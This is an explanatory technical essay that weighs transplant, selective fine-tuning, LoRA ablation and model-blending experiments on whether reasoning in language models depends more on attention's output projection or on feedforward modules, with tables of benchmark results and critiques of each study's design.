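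Feedforward modules can't replace attention in the same way. When Xue and colleagues gave all of attention's parameters to feedforward modules, the model did little better than guessing. Attention can take over storage from feedforward modules, though the model then needs some extra computation and training time. A model without attention needs another way to move information between positions, such as gMLP's position matrix.

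## Exchanging or retraining one module's weights

Freezing a module from the start of training shows what the rest of a new model can learn without it. But many abilities of current models come from later training. The main example is reasoning models, which developers make by training an existing language model further (fine-tuning) until it writes out long worked solutions before answering. Researchers can look for the weights responsible by copying one module's weights from the reasoning model into the original, or by repeating the fine-tuning with most modules frozen. One such study attributes reasoning to attention, but most of the others attribute it to feedforward modules.

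### What a transplant can show

A fine-tuned model B has the same architecture as the original model A, so a researcher can replace one kind of weight matrix in A with the matching matrices from B and leave everything else unchanged. If the hybrid can do something that only B could do before, the copied weights were enough to produce that ability, given the rest of A. But A may already have had most of the ability, in which case the copied weights only brought it out.

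A failed transplant is much weaker evidence. Fine-tuning changes all the modules together, so the new weights may work only in combination. Suppose the score of the right answer is the product of two numbers, one set by the attention weights and the other by the feedforward weights. Both numbers are 1 in model A, for a score of 1, and both are −2 in model B, for a score of 4. Copying either number from B into A gives a score of −2, which is worse than A's original score, even though B's higher score depends on both changes.

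### Copying weights from a reasoning model

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, proposed that reasoning depends mainly on attention's output projection, $W_O$. They first compared models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with reasoning versions that DeepSeek had made from them. They measured the change in each matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. The output projection had the second-largest change in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the largest in the bigger ones. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, its change was at least twice that of any other matrix. This is striking because the feedforward matrices have more weights over which changes can add up.

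They also divided each weight's change by its original value. These ratios clustered around zero for every matrix except the output projection, where they had two peaks. The plots limit the ratios to between −1 and 1, which could create peaks if larger values were moved to the edges. A large change in weights also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on behaviour.

Copying weights between models tests a module's contribution more directly. Shao and Wu replaced one group of matrices at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the matching group from its reasoning version. They tested the hybrids on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition.

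| Weights copied from the reasoning model | Score | Problems solved | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Attention output projection | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feedforward modules | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| All | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

With only the output projections copied and no further training, the hybrid solved almost as many problems as the reasoning model. But the result depends on four extra problems. If only those four results changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. Shao and Wu give no error bars. The hybrids also often produced nonsense through a chat interface but coherent text through plain generation.

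The hybrid with copied feedforward weights scored zero, but those weights could still matter for reasoning. In a published example, the hybrid repeated a few words about walking speeds over and over, so it couldn't have solved a problem even if the copied weights contained everything the reasoning model had learned. A useful reverse test would be to put the original output projections back into the reasoning model. If that removed its advantage, the reasoning model's own output projections would be necessary for the advantage as well as sufficient.

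In models with 7 billion parameters or more, copying the output projections still made the answers longer without lowering accuracy, but it no longer notably improved results on hard mathematics. Copying the other matrices still did serious damage. Shao and Wu attribute the failure to a mismatch between the two models' normalization weights, the learned constants that rescale each coordinate. When they copied those weights too, the hybrid still failed to reason well, and they suspect that the rest of the original model was incompatible with the copied normalization weights. The failed transplants don't refute their hypothesis, but the successful one comes from a single small model.

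### Fine-tuning only the output projection

For larger models, Shao and Wu switched to selective fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions, freezing different parts of the network in each version. In every version they also trained the normalization weights, the embeddings and the unembedding, because training failed to converge when the embeddings and unembedding were frozen.

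The table shows the number of AIME problems solved and the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Weights trained in the blocks | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | No fine-tuning | 5 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| 32B | Normalization only | 6 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| 32B | Output projection | 11 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
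| 32B | All attention matrices | 9 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| 32B | All weights | 11 | 90.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B | No fine-tuning | 4 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| 14B | Normalization only | 4 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| 14B | Output projection | 8 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| 14B | All attention matrices | 7 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| 14B | All weights | 8 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

Training the output projection matched full fine-tuning on AIME at both model sizes, and for the 32-billion-parameter model each training step took less than a third of the time. In that larger model, it achieved 77 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning on MATH-500 and only 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, both of which have many more questions than AIME. The output projection clearly contributed to these gains, because training only the embeddings, unembedding and normalization weights lowered the scores on both tests.

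No version trained the feedforward modules without the attention matrices, so we can't tell whether the output projection is special or whether training a similar number of feedforward weights would have worked as well. The closest comparison suggests that feedforward training helps. Training the feedforward modules along with all the attention matrices, rather than the attention matrices alone, raised the larger model's results by two AIME problems, 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 6.6 points on GPQA Diamond.

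Shao and Wu use the training loss to argue that full fine-tuning overfits, probably because the feedforward modules memorise the training set. If it did overfit, this did no visible harm, since full fine-tuning scored best or tied for best on every test.

### Destroying one matrix at a time

Shao and Wu also damaged Qwen2.5-32B to find out which matrices it needs for ordinary conversation. In blocks 5 to 30 of 64, they set one kind of matrix to zero or filled it with random numbers. Destroying the query, key or any feedforward matrix turned the output into nonsense. When they destroyed the output projection by either method, the model still wrote meaningful sentences that fitted the conversation. It also did so when they zeroed the value matrix, but randomising that matrix produced sentences that did not fit.

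They conjecture that the output projection is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other matrices for conversation. A simpler reading is that the model can converse without most of the attention output from those blocks. Zeroing either the value matrix or the output projection removes that output. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that large models tolerate the loss of many attention modules. Zeroing the query or key matrix instead makes all the attention scores equal, so each head adds an unweighted average of earlier positions to the residual stream.

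The experiment also supports only half of the conjecture, because it did not compare how well the damaged models reasoned. A model that writes nonsense can't solve mathematics problems either, so destroying the feedforward matrices must have ruined both its language and its reasoning. The published ratings cover a single conversation, although Shao and Wu observed similar patterns in others.

### Removing adapters trained for reasoning

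Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same 32-billion-parameter model. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. A rank-1 adapter adds one direction to the output in proportion to how much of another direction the input contains. Ward and colleagues attached a rank-1 adapter to each of the four attention matrices and three feedforward matrices in every block. The 448 adapters together had less than 0.03 percent as many parameters as the model.

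The adapters, trained on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, achieved 73 to 90 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The researchers then removed all the adapters of one kind. The table converts their scores to numbers of correct answers.

| Adapters in place | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 417 | 97 |
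| Attention and feedforward | 15 | 455 | 115 |
| Feedforward only | 11 | 450 | 102 |
| Attention only | 4 | 422 | 100 |

Removing the feedforward adapters hurt mathematics performance far more than removing the attention adapters. The model solved 11 fewer AIME problems and 33 fewer MATH-500 problems without the feedforward adapters, compared with four and five fewer without the attention adapters. On the science questions, the losses were nearly equal, at 15 and 13.

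On GPQA Diamond and AIME, the two kinds of adapter also depended on each other. The interaction on GPQA Diamond is 115 − 102 − 100 + 97 = 10, so ten of the 18 extra correct answers required both kinds. On AIME, seven of the eight extra correct answers required both, and the attention adapters alone left the model worse than before training. As in the transplant example, weights trained together can hurt performance when separated. On MATH-500, the interaction is zero.

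This ablation shows which adapters the trained model relied on, but not what attention adapters could have learned by themselves. The feedforward adapters also had three times as many parameters as the attention adapters, because a rank-1 adapter needs one number for each input and output of its matrix, and this model's feedforward modules are 27,648 wide.

### Training one kind of module with equal parameters

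Thinking Machines, an AI developer, avoids both problems in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). It trained attention-only and feedforward-only adapters separately and compared them at matching sizes. For Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 have 0.25 billion parameters, and feedforward-only adapters of rank 128 have 0.24 billion. The attention-only adapters did worse, and adding attention adapters to feedforward ones didn't help further. The company tried a range of learning rates for every set-up, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

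Attention-only adapters also did worse in a mixture-of-experts model, on a small set of reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning, where the model attempted mathematics problems and training made its successful attempts more likely. The reinforcement learning result matters because the supervised tests measured prediction loss, which can improve when a model learns the wording of solutions without reasoning better.

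Limited capacity is also a poor explanation for the reinforcement learning result. Thinking Machines estimate that training on about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies about 320,000 bits of information if each attempt provides one bit. Even rank-1 adapters for all of Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million parameters, about a third of them in attention, so attention adapters should have enough room for this information. More likely, attention adapters can't make some of the useful changes, or training has more trouble finding those changes.

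Studies from 2026 also found feedforward training effective, but their comparisons are incomplete. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B reached 93.7 percent on a set of easy science questions with the full set of adapters, but only 44.9 percent with adapters on the query, key and value matrices alone. Averaged over all the new tasks, feedforward-only adapters came within one point of the full set. However, the attention-only version left out the output projection, the matrix Shao and Wu consider most important.

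In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, feedforward-only adapters did about as well as adapters on all layers on most mathematics benchmarks, and slightly better on geometry problems with images. The paper infers that knowledge of theorems is stored mainly in feedforward modules. It did not test attention-only adapters, which might have done equally well.

### Blending two finished models

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) swapped whole modules rather than a single matrix, testing a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention weights and the original model's feedforward weights. The hybrid averaged 29.4 percent on four benchmarks and solved only 5.0 percent of AIME 2025 problems. Its answers also stayed short, averaging about 1,240 tokens. Retraining the normalization weights on a million tokens raised the average score only to 29.9 percent, so mismatched normalization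 can't easily explain the failure. But the hybrid also contained the reasoning model's query, key and value matrices, and swapping in those matrices had ruined Shao and Wu's small model.

So, Wu and Lin (2026), in *GRIP*, reduced the problem of incompatible weights by blending modules instead of replacing them. They used two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason at length and one trained to answer briefly. Each blended module has the weights

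$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{brief}}$$

The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for one kind of module and kept it at 0.5 for everything else. For attention, average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed between 69.0 and 72.2 percent, and the answers became at most 26 percent longer. Varying it for feedforward modules raised accuracy from 61.2 percent to a peak of 78.2 percent and lengthened the answers by 178 percent.

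This is the best evidence from exchanging weights that feedforward modules hold most of the difference between a reasoning model and one that answers briefly. No hybrid combined entirely new weights in one type of module with entirely old weights in the other. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not adjust for the larger size of the feedforward modules.

The choice of individual weights can also matter more than the kind of module. *ReasonAny* (2026) added selected weight changes from a reasoning model to Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting model scored 83.2 percent on GSM8K school mathematics problems when given the 10 percent of changes with the smallest gradients, but its performance collapsed when given those with the largest. A poor choice of weights could therefore make a module seem unsuitable for transplanting.

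These findings about reasoning may not extend to other behaviours. *Steer2Edit* (2026) changed weights directly and found that larger feedforward edits shortened a model's reasoning substantially while preserving its accuracy. Attention edits had little effect on length but mattered more than feedforward edits for safety and truthfulness.

### Old feedforward weights with new attention weights

A transplant is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what the model learned at each stage. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, used sequences of 100 random bits, which a model can predict only by memorising them. The researchers generated 100,000 sequences and showed some far more often than others. They trained one-layer models on this set for 40,000 steps, then switched to a new set of random sequences for another 40,000.

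By the end of training, the models predicted the new sequences well but could no longer predict the old ones. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the feedforward weights saved just before the switch to the new sequences. Without further training, this hybrid partly recovered the old sequences, predicting them with above-chance accuracy (chance is 50 percent per bit).

The old feedforward weights therefore contained information about particular sequences that later attention weights could still use. But the final attention weights developed from the earlier ones, so they might also have contained traces of the old sequences. Testing the old attention weights with the new feedforward weights would help rule this out, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the reverse combination.

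Another measurement suggests why new attention could work with old memories. The researchers gave the models sequences they had never seen and trained linear classifiers to identify each sequence from the activations. Accuracy was above 80 percent with attention outputs but well below 50 percent with feedforward outputs. Many heads had learned to read fixed positions in any sequence, so attention may provide a general code that remains useful after the data change. This also fits the models' faster learning after the switch, when the largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once.

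These results support the common claim about storage more directly than the reasoning studies do, because the random bits contain no patterns to reason about. However, the results come from small models with a single attention layer, and in Nichani and colleagues' theory, attention can also store associations.

### What could reconcile the reasoning results

Shao and Wu measured different things than Ward and colleagues did. Three differences between the experiments could explain much of the apparent conflict in their results.

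The adapters are far smaller than the matrices that Shao and Wu trained. The output projections of the 32-billion-parameter model have about 1.7 billion weights, roughly 800 times as many as all the rank-1 attention adapters. Shao and Wu also trained 1.5 billion parameters in the embeddings and unembedding. Attention may produce the behaviour when that many parameters are trained, while a small adapter achieves more in the feedforward modules.

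Parameter count alone doesn't explain the feedforward advantage, because feedforward adapters also did better in Thinking Machines' size-matched comparison. However, that comparison limited each attention matrix to a low-rank change and spread the parameters over several matrices, so it did not test unrestricted training of the output projection alone.

Copied feedforward weights failed in Shao and Wu's hybrids because they had to work with attention weights they had not been trained with. In selective fine-tuning, in contrast, the trained weights can adapt to the frozen ones. A retrained attention output projection can change the inputs to the frozen feedforward modules, and therefore what they compute. Training attention alone could then improve reasoning even if the feedforward modules perform much of the computation. This would also fit the ablations by Chen, Yan and colleagues, in which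 both kinds of module contributed throughout a logic problem.

Shao and Wu also scored their models differently, preventing the fine-tuned models from ending their reasoning and adding the word "Wait" twice to make them continue. Because feedforward weights had the greatest influence on the length of reasoning in the blending and editing experiments, forcing every fine-tuned model to reason for longer could hide part of the benefit of training those weights. The original model solved five AIME problems in Shao and Wu's evaluation but seven in Ward and colleagues', and full fine-tuning reached 11 in one study and 18 in the other. The differences in training data and testing were therefore large enough to affect the results.

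The most useful next experiment would add a feedforward-only version to Shao and Wu's fine-tuning test. This version would train about 1.7 billion feedforward weights, freeze all the attention matrices and use the same data. Scoring both versions with and without the added "Wait", on more than 30 problems, would show whether the output projection has any advantage over a feedforward matrix.
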